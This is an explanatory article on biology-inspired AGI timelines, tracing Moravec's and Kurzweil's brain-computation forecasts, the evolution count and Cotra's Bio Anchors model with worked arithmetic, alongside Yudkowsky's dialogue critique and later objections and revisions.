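# Dating AGI from biology, and whether forecasting shortcuts can replace facts about AI

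## What is a biology-inspired timeline, and what is the dispute about?

A biology-inspired timeline forecasts when machines will match the human mind, based on how much computation living brains do. The forecaster estimates how many operations a brain performs, or how many evolution took to produce one, and then uses the rate at which computers are getting cheaper to estimate when somebody could afford a machine that performs that many. The roboticist Hans Moravec was already making such estimates in the 1970s. The most careful one is a 2020 draft report known as Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety.

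In December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the late 1990s, attacked the whole tradition in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The piece is an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with Moravec in 1988, the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the early 2000s and Open Philanthropy in 2020. An invented character named Humbali keeps interrupting to tell him to be less sure of himself. Yudkowsky made up nearly all the lines, so the dialogue is not a reliable source for what Moravec and Kurzweil claimed. Moravec's actual claims differ greatly from the ones he makes in the dialogue.

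Everyone in the dispute wants to date the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about everything a human mind can do, though Moravec wrote before the term existed. Cotra's target is "transformative AI", software with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Such software would probably have to be about as capable as a person, but the definition doesn't require it. A timeline is a forecast of when such AI will arrive, and the better ones give a probability for each year instead of a single date.

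A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a job in total FLOP. The difference matters because modern AI systems are first trained and then run, and these stages need very different amounts of computation. Training is the long process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it does its task well; running the model means using it afterwards. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten reviewing Cotra's report, illustrates the gap with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 runs on a machine perhaps ten times better than an average desktop. Training it took a giant supercomputer some months, and would have taken tens to hundreds of years on the smaller machine. An estimate of the brain's operations per second is therefore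 an estimate of the computation needed to run a mind, not to create one.

### Moravec and the retina

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, whose layers of cells detect edges and movement before signals reach the brain. Researchers understood this circuit better than any other large one in the nervous system, and robot-vision programs did much the same job, so he could estimate how many computer instructions it would take to match the retina. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which carries the signal for one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. Multiplying a million fibres by 100 instructions and ten images a second gives a billion, or 10^9, instructions per second.

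The next step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is much shakier. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that for his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second. For his next book he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. Either way, he had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per neuron, or per cubic centimetre, as the retina, the one small part he could check.

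In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec observes that supercomputers will reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010 and concludes that strong AI should arrive around then. Commenters on the dialogue soon disputed this account of Moravec's views. The AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted the passage he took to be Yudkowsky's source, in which Moravec expects a supercomputer costing $10 million to reach humanlike computing power before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030. Another commenter pointed to the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in *Mind Children*, which means 2028. Moravec (1991) also gives a later date in *The Universal Robot*, which repeats the figure of 10^13 and predicts robots that reason, with most human abilities, between 2030 and 2040.

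So Moravec's 2010 date was for a supercomputer. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's version was uncharitable and probably a misreading, and that the real forecast was something like 2010 to 2030 with broad error bars. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec may have been making an updated version of the argument by 1998. That might answer the objection for the later book, but the phrase about forty years comes from 1988. In fairness to Yudkowsky, Moravec did once suggest truly smart machines by 2010, though he argued for it differently, by comparing the pace of electronics with the pace at which nervous systems had evolved.

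The hardware half of the forecast held up well. Moravec reports that several supercomputers had passed 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s, including a cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes that cost about six million dollars. Yudkowsky gives the year as 2008 and says that Moravec "just about nailed this part". Nobody produced human-level AI with these machines, which is strong evidence against the forecast in Yudkowsky's dialogue but much weaker evidence against the one Moravec published. Moravec expected the breakthrough when ordinary robotics laboratories could afford such computing power, and he notes that nobody had made the supercomputers available for robotics.

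### Why large errors moved the date so little

Yudkowsky's Moravec has a defence ready for anyone who doubts the number. Perhaps the estimate is off by a factor of ten; it could hardly be off by a factor of a thousand, and even that would be "just 10 years of Moore's Law". (Moore's Law is strictly the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In these arguments it stands for the general fall in the price of computing.)

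The defence rests on how exponential growth treats mistakes. Suppose that the computing power a given sum will buy doubles every *T* years, and that the brain really needs *k* times as much as the forecaster thought. The machine then arrives late by

delay = *T* × log₂ *k*

For *k* = 1,000 the logarithm is almost exactly ten, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. An error of three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) therefore shifts the forecast date by about ten years if computing power doubles every year, and by about twenty if it doubles every two years.

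The ten-year figure in the dialogue therefore needs yearly doubling, which was Kurzweil's rate. Fortune reports that he told an audience that doubling every year means multiplying by 1,000 in ten years. Moravec wrote in 1991 that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so by his own reckoning the error would have moved his date by two decades. That is still a small shift for so large an error, which may help explain the method's appeal. Nobody knew how much computation the brain does to within a factor of a hundred, yet the forecast seemed good to within a decade or two. Moravec raised his estimate tenfold between the two books, but his date for a $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030 because prices had begun to fall faster.

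Moravec's forecasts changed more because of how much he expected people to spend on a computer than because of his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1974, he first put the brain at about 10^12 operations per second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble that much power in about ten years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) judged the computers of the day up to a million times too slow but still thought that engineers could close the gap in a decade. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo project for AI and predicted that a supercomputer would be powerful enough in twenty years. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected anyone to spend even that much, so he based his forecast on machines costing about $10,000, which gave a date of 2020 or 2030. The forecast had moved back by some forty years.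 His estimate for the brain had increased tenfold, which would explain less than seven years of that delay at the rate of progress he assumed.

The formula also allows for only one kind of mistake, getting the size of the number wrong. If a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing intelligent until somebody works out how to program it, no value of *k* can represent the delay.

### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar brain

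Kurzweil kept Moravec's method but relied more on the growth curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that this speed doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, and he concluded that the growth rate was itself increasing.

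Yudkowsky has Kurzweil use 2 × 10^16 operations per second for the brain, which is 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure. Kurzweil wrote in his essay that the brain has a hundred trillion connections between neurons, and multiplying that by 200 operations a second per connection gives 2 × 10^16. Counting every connection as fully busy gives a much higher answer than estimating how much work a piece of nervous tissue gets done. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec makes this point, arguing that a retina does not seem to get one operation's worth of work out of every signal at every connection.

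The dates in the dialogue match a list of Kurzweil's predictions in *Ray Kurzweil* (2004), a post on the weblog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way. Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in 2023 and of the entire human race in 2049, and that by 2059 the computing power of the human race would cost one cent. He expected a brain's worth of computing power for $1,000 seven years sooner than Moravec did, even though his estimate of how much computing the brain does was thousands of times higher. He expected computing power per dollar to grow fast enough to more than make up the difference.

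Yudkowsky objected to the later dates. Going from one brain to roughly ten billion brains in 26 years means doubling about every nine months. By Kurzweil's own account, machines would already be the equals of people throughout that period. Yudkowsky recalls asking him at a talk in about 2004 why the graph would continue on the same track if AIs thousands of times faster than human engineers were designing the chips. Kurzweil answered that the AIs' faster research would keep it on track. In Yudkowsky's view, this treated the graph as the cause, when it was human engineers thinking at human speed who had produced the graph.

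The dialogue also leaves out that Kurzweil did not think hardware was enough. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a research group's reconstruction of his 2005 book, quotes him calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and researchers were quick to turn the data into working models. On that basis he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation as convincingly as a person, by 2029. His 2023 date was therefore for hardware, much as Moravec's 2010 date had been. AI Impacts points out that although Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, he never converts this growth into years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time for the hardware.

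### Counting evolution instead

Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated the computation needed to run a brain, whereas the third approach is to estimate the computation it took to evolve one. Yudkowsky attributes it to "Somebody on the Internet" in about 2006, who added up all the operations that any nervous system performed before modern humans appeared, got 10^43, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he has forgotten the exact figure and remembers only "10^40-something". He gives no name or publication, so readers can't check the original. The order of magnitude is at least believable, since Alexander reports that a similar count Cotra made later came to about 10^41.

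The figure 10^43 is a total number of operations, while 10^13 was a speed in operations per second. A computer that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain would need 10^30 seconds to perform 10^43 operations, far longer than the age of the universe. To finish within one year, a machine would need to perform about 3 × 10^35 operations per second, more than twenty-two orders of magnitude above the brain. Even with exponential growth in computing speed, closing that gap would add about 150 years to the forecast at Moravec's rate of a thousandfold every twenty years, or about 75 years at Kurzweil's yearly doubling.

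Yudkowsky defends Moravec against Somebody's complaint that he estimated the computation needed to run a mind but forgot the computation needed to create one. The complaint looks obvious to anyone who grew up with modern AI, but in 1988 a programmer could write a chess program that searched through possible moves and run it without any training. Neural networks more than a few layers deep did not work, and almost nobody expected training to take thousands or millions of times as much computation as use. Repeating all of evolution, however, is what someone would do with no idea how to design a mind, and Yudkowsky says he found the estimate of the computation this would take ridiculously large as soon as he saw it.

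### Two complaints that are easy to confuse

Cotra's report belongs to this line of work and tries to correct its flaws. It starts from the brain's running speed, adds an estimate of the computation needed for training, and gives probabilities where earlier authors gave years, with a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052. The question mattered to Open Philanthropy because its beliefs about timing affected what got funded. According to Alexander, the foundation had some $20 billion and probably supplied most of the money in AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, its chief executive at the time, wrote a summary of the report and later a reply to Yudkowsky. Alexander's review introduced the dispute to a wider audience. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who went on to publish timelines of his own, took a middle position in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue. He put little weight on the figures that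 assume a brain-sized network and thought Cotra's framework would work without them.

The first of Yudkowsky's two complaints is about Bio Anchors as a calculation. Cotra's argument is at the object level, meaning that it relies on facts about the thing it forecasts, such as the price of computing and how quickly training methods improve. Yudkowsky thinks these are the wrong facts. In his view, a brain's computation has so little bearing on what the first AGI will need that estimating it more carefully can't help. He says the same of Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts and of the evolution count.

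The second complaint is about how some people use the answer, and Humbali represents these people. In the 1988 scene, Humbali concedes that Moravec has proved nothing for certain, but insists that 2010 is still the base rate. A base rate is how often, or how soon, something happened across a set of similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Forecasting from it is called taking the outside view, while reasoning from the details of the case at hand is called taking the inside view. Humbali demands that anyone unsure of their own inside view move towards the base rate, and says it is arrogant to refuse. This is a meta-level method, a rule for arriving at a forecast without looking at how AI works. Humbali makes the same accusation of overconfidence in later scenes, but by 2006 wants everyone to centre their estimates on 10^43 operations instead of 2010, and by 2020 treats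 Open Philanthropy's 2050 as the proper default.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the two in the last exchange of the dialogue. The Open Philanthropy character asks whether he is saying that they argue like Humbali. He says no, and that this is why he gave those lines to a separate character. He credits the foundation with keeping mostly to the object level, which he calls a more dignified stance than his own, and explains that he had recently met an effective altruist who seemed offended that he did not adjust his views towards Open Philanthropy's. He gives some credit even to the anonymous person who made the evolution count, for being wrong only about the facts.

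The two complaints are independent. Yudkowsky's objection to Humbali would not apply to someone who went through Cotra's steps, found them sound and adopted her date. It is also consistent to think the calculation worthless and still hold that people who are unsure should lean towards the consensus of informed forecasters, whatever that consensus is. A forecast can also become a default without anybody arguing that it should, because the organisation behind it funds most of the field.

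## How does the Bio Anchors report arrive at a date?

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out to find when an AI developer could first afford to train a "transformative model". By this she means a single AI system that would amount to transformative AI once people were running many copies of it. She first estimates how much computation the training would take if researchers had only the methods of 2020 and a few years to apply them. She then projects how much computation a developer could buy in each later year, and how much further it would go as methods improved. The forecast date is the first year *Y* in which

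*S*(*Y*) × *D*(*Y*) × *A*(*Y*) ≥ *R*

Here *S* is the number of dollars the biggest spender will put into one training run, *D* is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and *A* is the factor by which algorithmic progress has cut the computation needed. Forecasters call the product of these three "effective compute". *R* is the number of FLOP required with 2020 methods.

Biology affects the forecast only through *R*. Cotra is unsure of *R* by many orders of magnitude, so she gives it a probability distribution, while she projects a single path for each of the other three quantities. The probability for a given year is the share of the *R* distribution at or below that year's effective compute.

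### From the brain's speed to a training run

The starting figure comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the brain's computation. His conclusions appear in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. His central figure falls between Moravec's 10^13 to 10^14 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16.

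Cotra multiplied this by ten because she judged that the neural networks of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than brains. Her transformative model therefore uses about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that a subjective second is the time a system takes to process as much data as a person can in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The unit lets her compare a network with a person even if the network runs a thousand times faster.

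She also needed the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, because bigger networks need more training data. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She guessed from how fast people read, talk and react that a system working at human pace would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. She settled on roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses (connections between neurons) in a human brain.

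The computation for training is then

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

where *F* is FLOP per subjective second, *P* is the number of parameters, *K* × *P*^α is the number of data points the network must see, and *H* is the length of each data point in subjective seconds. Cotra fitted *K* and α to existing networks, and uses 1,700 and 0.8 in an example. A network with ten times the parameters would then need about six times the data points.

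As an example, Cotra asks why nobody had yet trained a network to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes this would take a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and that each data point is an hour of play. The formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody was going to pay that much for a system that learns video games, so its absence in 2020 was not evidence against her framework.

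### How long before the system knows whether it did well?

*H* is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. For a network learning to write grammatical English, the horizon is about one word. If the task is to write a novel and the only feedback is a verdict on the finished book, the horizon could be years. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible.

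Cotra's case for long horizons begins with how inefficiently the networks of the time learned. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that anyone could write such a good learning algorithm by hand, so she expected researchers to use "meta-learning", in which ordinary training produces a network that has its own, better way of learning. Evolution presumably produced animals' ability to learn in a similar way, and each test of whether one animal learned better than another took a generation,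 which lasts months or years.

Against this, she listed several ways researchers might use shorter horizons. People can reward a system for steps that they expect to help later, as adults reward children for doing homework. A system can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, while a match lasts about twenty, but it still reached a high standard because its excellent close combat made up for mediocre strategy. Many jobs also consist of short tasks. Cotra thought that networks trained on short horizons could handle customer service calls or routine programming.

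She could not settle the question, so she split the range into three hypotheses, each covering a factor of a thousand. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium from there to about 12 days, and the long from there to 32 years. The median training requirements are about 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP, respectively. Multiplying her central values for the medium horizon gives about 2 × 10^35, several times her median, which she obtained by combining whole distributions.

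### Lifetime, genome and evolution

Three more anchors skip some or all of this. The lifetime anchor estimates how much computation one brain does as a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, to 10^27 FLOP, because networks need far more data than children do, babies are born with useful expectations about faces and objects, and human products tend to cost far more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She admits the factor is somewhat arbitrary.

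She then adjusted all the anchors because transformative AI did not yet exist. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a run of that size, or one somewhat larger, could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, most heavily near 10^23. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median up to 10^28. The short-horizon hypothesis lost about 10%, and the others hardly changed.

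The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized running compute and the long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters, one for each of the 7.5 × 10^8 bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, without setting each synapse separately. The median estimate of training compute is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She also reran the video-game example with a genome's worth of parameters and found that training would have cost only two or three million dollars. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn like this, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

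The evolution anchor is Cotra's own version of the evolution count, starting from the first neurons. She took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons perform perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, and assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at a time. Over 10^16 seconds, this makes 10^41 FLOP. She thought that people could run the process with far less computation than nature did, for instance by using smaller populations, but she did not reduce the total, in order to offset whatever she had left out, such as the computation inside cells before neurons evolved. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

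### How she weighted the anchors

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | none given | 10% |

Cotra presents the weights as judgements. She first gave a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. In support, she pointed out that AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than the ancestors of humans performed in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first jellyfish-like animals. She thought a reader could defend 75%, but did not see how anyone could defend 50% or less. She then gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement,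 or less computation, would be enough, though she could see how someone might say one third. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because the shortcuts listed above seemed likely to shorten a horizon of months to hours or days, but less likely to shorten it to seconds.

Cotra combined the anchors by adding their distributions together in proportion to their weights. This treats them as competing hypotheses, at most one of which is right. A comment thread under *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a forum post introducing a review of her report, discusses a different rule. If two bell-shaped distributions are separate pieces of evidence about the same number, Bayesian statistics combines them into a single bell curve, centred on an average that gives more weight to the more precise one. Suppose that one anchor points to 10^31 and another to 10^38, each give or take three orders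 of magnitude. Cotra's rule keeps both as possibilities, while the Bayesian rule gives a single estimate near 3 × 10^34, give or take about two orders of magnitude. Cotra's rule seems better here, because the anchors rest on conflicting accounts of how training would work and are nothing like repeated measurements. But it also means that much of the spread in her forecast comes from her own uncertainty about which account is right.

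### When somebody could pay for it

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, which she thought slightly optimistic. According to Epoch AI, she expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years and to level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. After two halvings, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, when her projections start.

She expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based that ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. After that, spending could grow only as fast as GDP, which she put at 3% a year.

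Algorithmic progress has the least support of the three, and Cotra says she spent less time on it than on the other parts of the model, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* by Scott Alexander. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI. They trained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means that the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers could directly measure and improve image classification, but nobody can measure progress towards a transformative model that does not exist yet. She also capped the total gain, at a factor of 100 for the anchors that require the least computation,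 rising to 100,000 for evolution.

Her best-guess numbers are enough to calculate a year for the medium-horizon anchor, which has a median requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The table below uses the assumptions that this requirement halves every three years, counted from 2025, and that the US economy was $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training run | FLOP it buys | Algorithmic gain | Effective FLOP |
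|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 1 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 10 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 2048 | 2.4 × 10^20 | $480 billion | 1.1 × 10^32 | 203 | 2.3 × 10^34 |
| 2049 | 3.1 × 10^20 | $495 billion | 1.5 × 10^32 | 256 | 3.9 × 10^34 |

The date is 2049. Spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s, so after that the date depends mostly on hardware and algorithms. The same arithmetic gives 2029 for the lifetime anchor, 2037 for the short horizon, 2045 for the genome, 2064 for the long horizon and 2078 for evolution. These years are only for the medians, and each anchor's distribution spans several orders of magnitude, which spreads its probability over decades.

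### The output, and what it is a probability of

According to Epoch AI, Cotra's combined model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision. Part of the remaining 22% comes from the possibility that no anchor is high enough. In that case, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century, which she called a somewhat conservative assumption.

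Strictly, these are probabilities that enough computation to train a transformative model will be affordable, not that the model will exist. Epoch AI notes that Cotra thought they overstated the chance of transformative AI in the early years, when something other than computation, such as regulation, could hold a developer up. She thought they understated it for the later decades, because by then researchers would probably have found some way to build transformative AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Readers have often quoted 2050 as Cotra's forecast for the arrival of AGI without making this distinction, although she did mean the estimates of affordable computation to inform estimates of when transformative AI would arrive.

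The target also differs slightly between accounts. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, applies the same calculation to AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance. He called it the forecast he found most informative, with caveats. The calculation doesn't distinguish his target from Cotra's, because the anchors are estimates of what it takes to train something about as capable as a human brain. How such a system would affect the economy or science is a separate judgement.

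### Which inputs carry the date

Horizon length affects the date more than anything else in the biological half. Going from the short horizon to the long one moves the median date from 2037 to 2064. The brain's computation, which Moravec and Kurzweil estimated, matters less. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Carlsmith thought, the network has ten times the parameters and also needs more data, so the training requirement rises about a hundredfold, as Cotra points out. In the example, this delays the medium-horizon date by only ten years, from 2049 to 2059. A tenfold error would shift Kurzweil's or Moravec's date by less, three to seven years, because they estimated only the computation needed to run a mind.

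Changing the economic inputs can move the date further than changing the biological ones. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, about computing prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their answers into Cotra's model and keeps her distribution for *R*. This moves the median from 2050 to about 2090 without changing any biological assumption. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the requirement to halve every 1.6 years. They were much more pessimistic about spending, expecting the largest training run to cost $35 million, where she assumed $1 billion, and spending to double only about every eight years.

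The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower complaint, that the model relies on Moore's law. The worked example supports this. Between 2025 and 2049 effective compute grows by eight orders of magnitude, with cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms each supplying between two and three of them. If spending stays at $1 billion forever, the date moves only to 2066, and if algorithms never improve, it moves to 2067. But if computing stops getting cheaper in 2025, the medium-horizon requirement is still more than thirty times the effective compute available in 2100. Only hardware can close the gap in the long run, because Cotra gave spending and algorithms fairly low ceilings and left hardware room to improve more than a millionfold.

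In its defense, Bio Anchors does not assume endless exponential growth, since its computing prices eventually level off. It is also reasonable to rely on a trend that has held for many decades, provided that one says so. But the complaint is right that the date depends on what a reader believes about computing prices. Someone who expects prices to halve every five years, half as fast as in the example, should move its date from 2049 to 2060, whatever they think about brains.

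Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that Cotra used fixed values where she needed distributions. She gives *R* a spread of many orders of magnitude but treats the future price of computing, the budget and the pace of algorithmic progress as known. In 2020 nobody knew whether better algorithms would halve the requirement every three years or every 16 months. In the example, the faster rate brings the date forward from 2049 to 2044, even with her ceiling on the total gain. Including this uncertainty would flatten the curve, adding probability both before 2030 and after 2100, but would not necessarily move the median much.

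Cotra partly addressed this problem by publishing a conservative and an aggressive forecast beside her best guess, along with a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own values. These help readers see how the model's output changes with its inputs. But she attached no probabilities to the three forecasts, so they can't be combined into one, and the commonly quoted figures (10%, 50% and 78%) come from the best guess alone. Hobbhahn's objection seems correct, and the problem is easy to fix because the model's structure can stay the same.

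In her 2022 review, Jennifer Lin questioned whether the network architectures of the time would scale up to AGI. She also pointed out that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible architectures that contains a general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. An estimate of *R* presupposes such a set. If the set being searched doesn't contain a general intelligence, more computation won't help researchers find one.

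The report considers the possibility that standard training methods get stuck on mediocre solutions however large the network, and Cotra says she sees no strong reason to be confident of it. Simple versions of those methods had already produced many useful abilities, including language modelling, which looks like an ingredient of many transformative tasks. Where networks fell short, as in learning new skills quickly, their small size was enough to explain it, because her framework implies that the largest networks of 2020 should be only somewhat more capable than bees. This is a fair answer to someone who is sure the methods will fail. It gives less support to the 80% probability that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough, because in 2020 a method that cannot work would have looked much the same as a network that was too small. Lin's doubt mainly affects how much weight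 to give the bottom row of the table of anchors, where Cotra put 10% and said that 25% would be defensible.

### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040, a change that *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* also records. One reason was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI to systems that automate AI research, after which everything else might follow quickly. She did not make the change because of any new estimate of the brain's computation.

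Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model in 2023. In Bio Anchors, hardware and algorithms improve and spending grows at rates Cotra fixed in advance, and AI contributes to none of this until the transformative model arrives. In Davidson's version, AI systems take over tasks gradually. As they automate part of the economy, investors put more money into AI, and as they automate part of the research, chips and algorithms improve faster. With this feedback, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Kurzweil in about 2004.

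## Why does Yudkowsky say that no such calculation can give a date?

Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the date of AGI depends on three things, and that forecasters can graph only one of them, the computing power available, which has risen steadily for decades. The second, knowledge of how to build a mind, also grows, but nobody has a good way to measure it. The third is how much computing power people with a given level of that knowledge would need to build AGI, and he says we know almost nothing about that.

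In symbols, AGI becomes possible in the first year *t* in which

*C*(*t*) ≥ *N*(*K*(*t*))

*C* is the computing power available, *K* is the state of knowledge, and *N*(*K*) is the computing power that people with that knowledge would need to build AGI. *C* rises, and *N* falls because researchers keep finding better methods and seldom forget them. Yudkowsky is confident that AGI will arrive because he expects *C* to exceed *N* eventually. But nobody can use *C* alone to work out when that will happen. Moravec's forecast of supercomputer power was nearly right, and in Yudkowsky's view it still didn't help to date AGI.

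Yudkowsky thinks *N* can vary enormously. If researchers in 1960 had had an unlimited computer, their quickest route to AGI might have been to evolve programs in a vast tournament, using about 10^43 operations. By 2020 researchers had gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly nudging its parameters in the direction that reduces its errors. He estimates that this cut the number of operations needed by ten orders of magnitude. At the other extreme, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

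In Cotra's model, *R* and *A* stand for the two things Yudkowsky calls unknown. He objects that she had no good way to estimate either.

### A known trend and an unknown threshold

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point. Even if this law were exactly true, we would know that the danger grows every year, but not when it becomes urgent, because nobody knows what the minimum is today.

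Someone could guess the current minimum. If it is 200 and the cleverest people alive have an IQ of 190, the minimum has ten points left to fall, which takes 15 years. If it is really 230, the fall takes 60 years, and if it is 192, three years. The law holds in every case, and the date comes entirely from the guess. Yudkowsky adds that estimating the minimum in several ways, putting wide error bars on each estimate and blending the results would not help, because every estimate would be groundless. He means this as a description of Bio Anchors.

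ESRogs, a commenter on the dialogue, thought this asked too much. ESRogs argued that although we don't know how efficiently future AI will use computation compared with the brain, we can put a probability distribution on that too. It also seemed useful to ESRogs to pin down the quantities we can estimate, such as how much computation the brain does.

The computation required for AGI can be written as the brain's computation multiplied by a conversion factor. The brain's figure helps only if there is some reason to think that the conversion factor lies in a fairly narrow range. Suppose a forecaster is unsure of the brain's figure by two orders of magnitude either way, and of the conversion factor by six. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of 2² + 6², or about 6.3 orders of magnitude, and perfect knowledge of the brain would only reduce it to 6. ESRogs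 is right that the forecaster can write down a distribution, but in this example neuroscience does almost nothing to narrow it.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thinks we can't date AGI by estimating when computers will match the brain's computation, and he argues for this by comparing computation with electric power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that AGI will also run on 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. If matching the brain's use of a resource were a sound way to date AGI, it should work for power as well as for computation.

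Yudkowsky thinks the only difference between comparing energy use and comparing computation is how much we know. We know roughly how the body turns food into the fuel that neurons burn, and how a chip uses electricity, so we can see that the two have little in common. We know far less about how brains use computation, and nothing about how the first AGI will use it. This ignorance makes comparing their computation look less silly, but it gives us no reason to expect the two numbers to match. If we learned the details, he expects we would find differences as large as those between a stomach and a power supply.

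Karnofsky replied by describing a world in which he would take a forecast based on power seriously:

- People could separate the power that does useful computing from the power that a machine wastes.
- AI got steadily better as it used more of this useful power.
- Machines were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's consumption.
- AI was only now starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers had never managed to reduce to explicit rules.
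- AI had seemed about as capable as an insect at around the time it used as much power as an insect.
- There was no obviously better measure to use instead.

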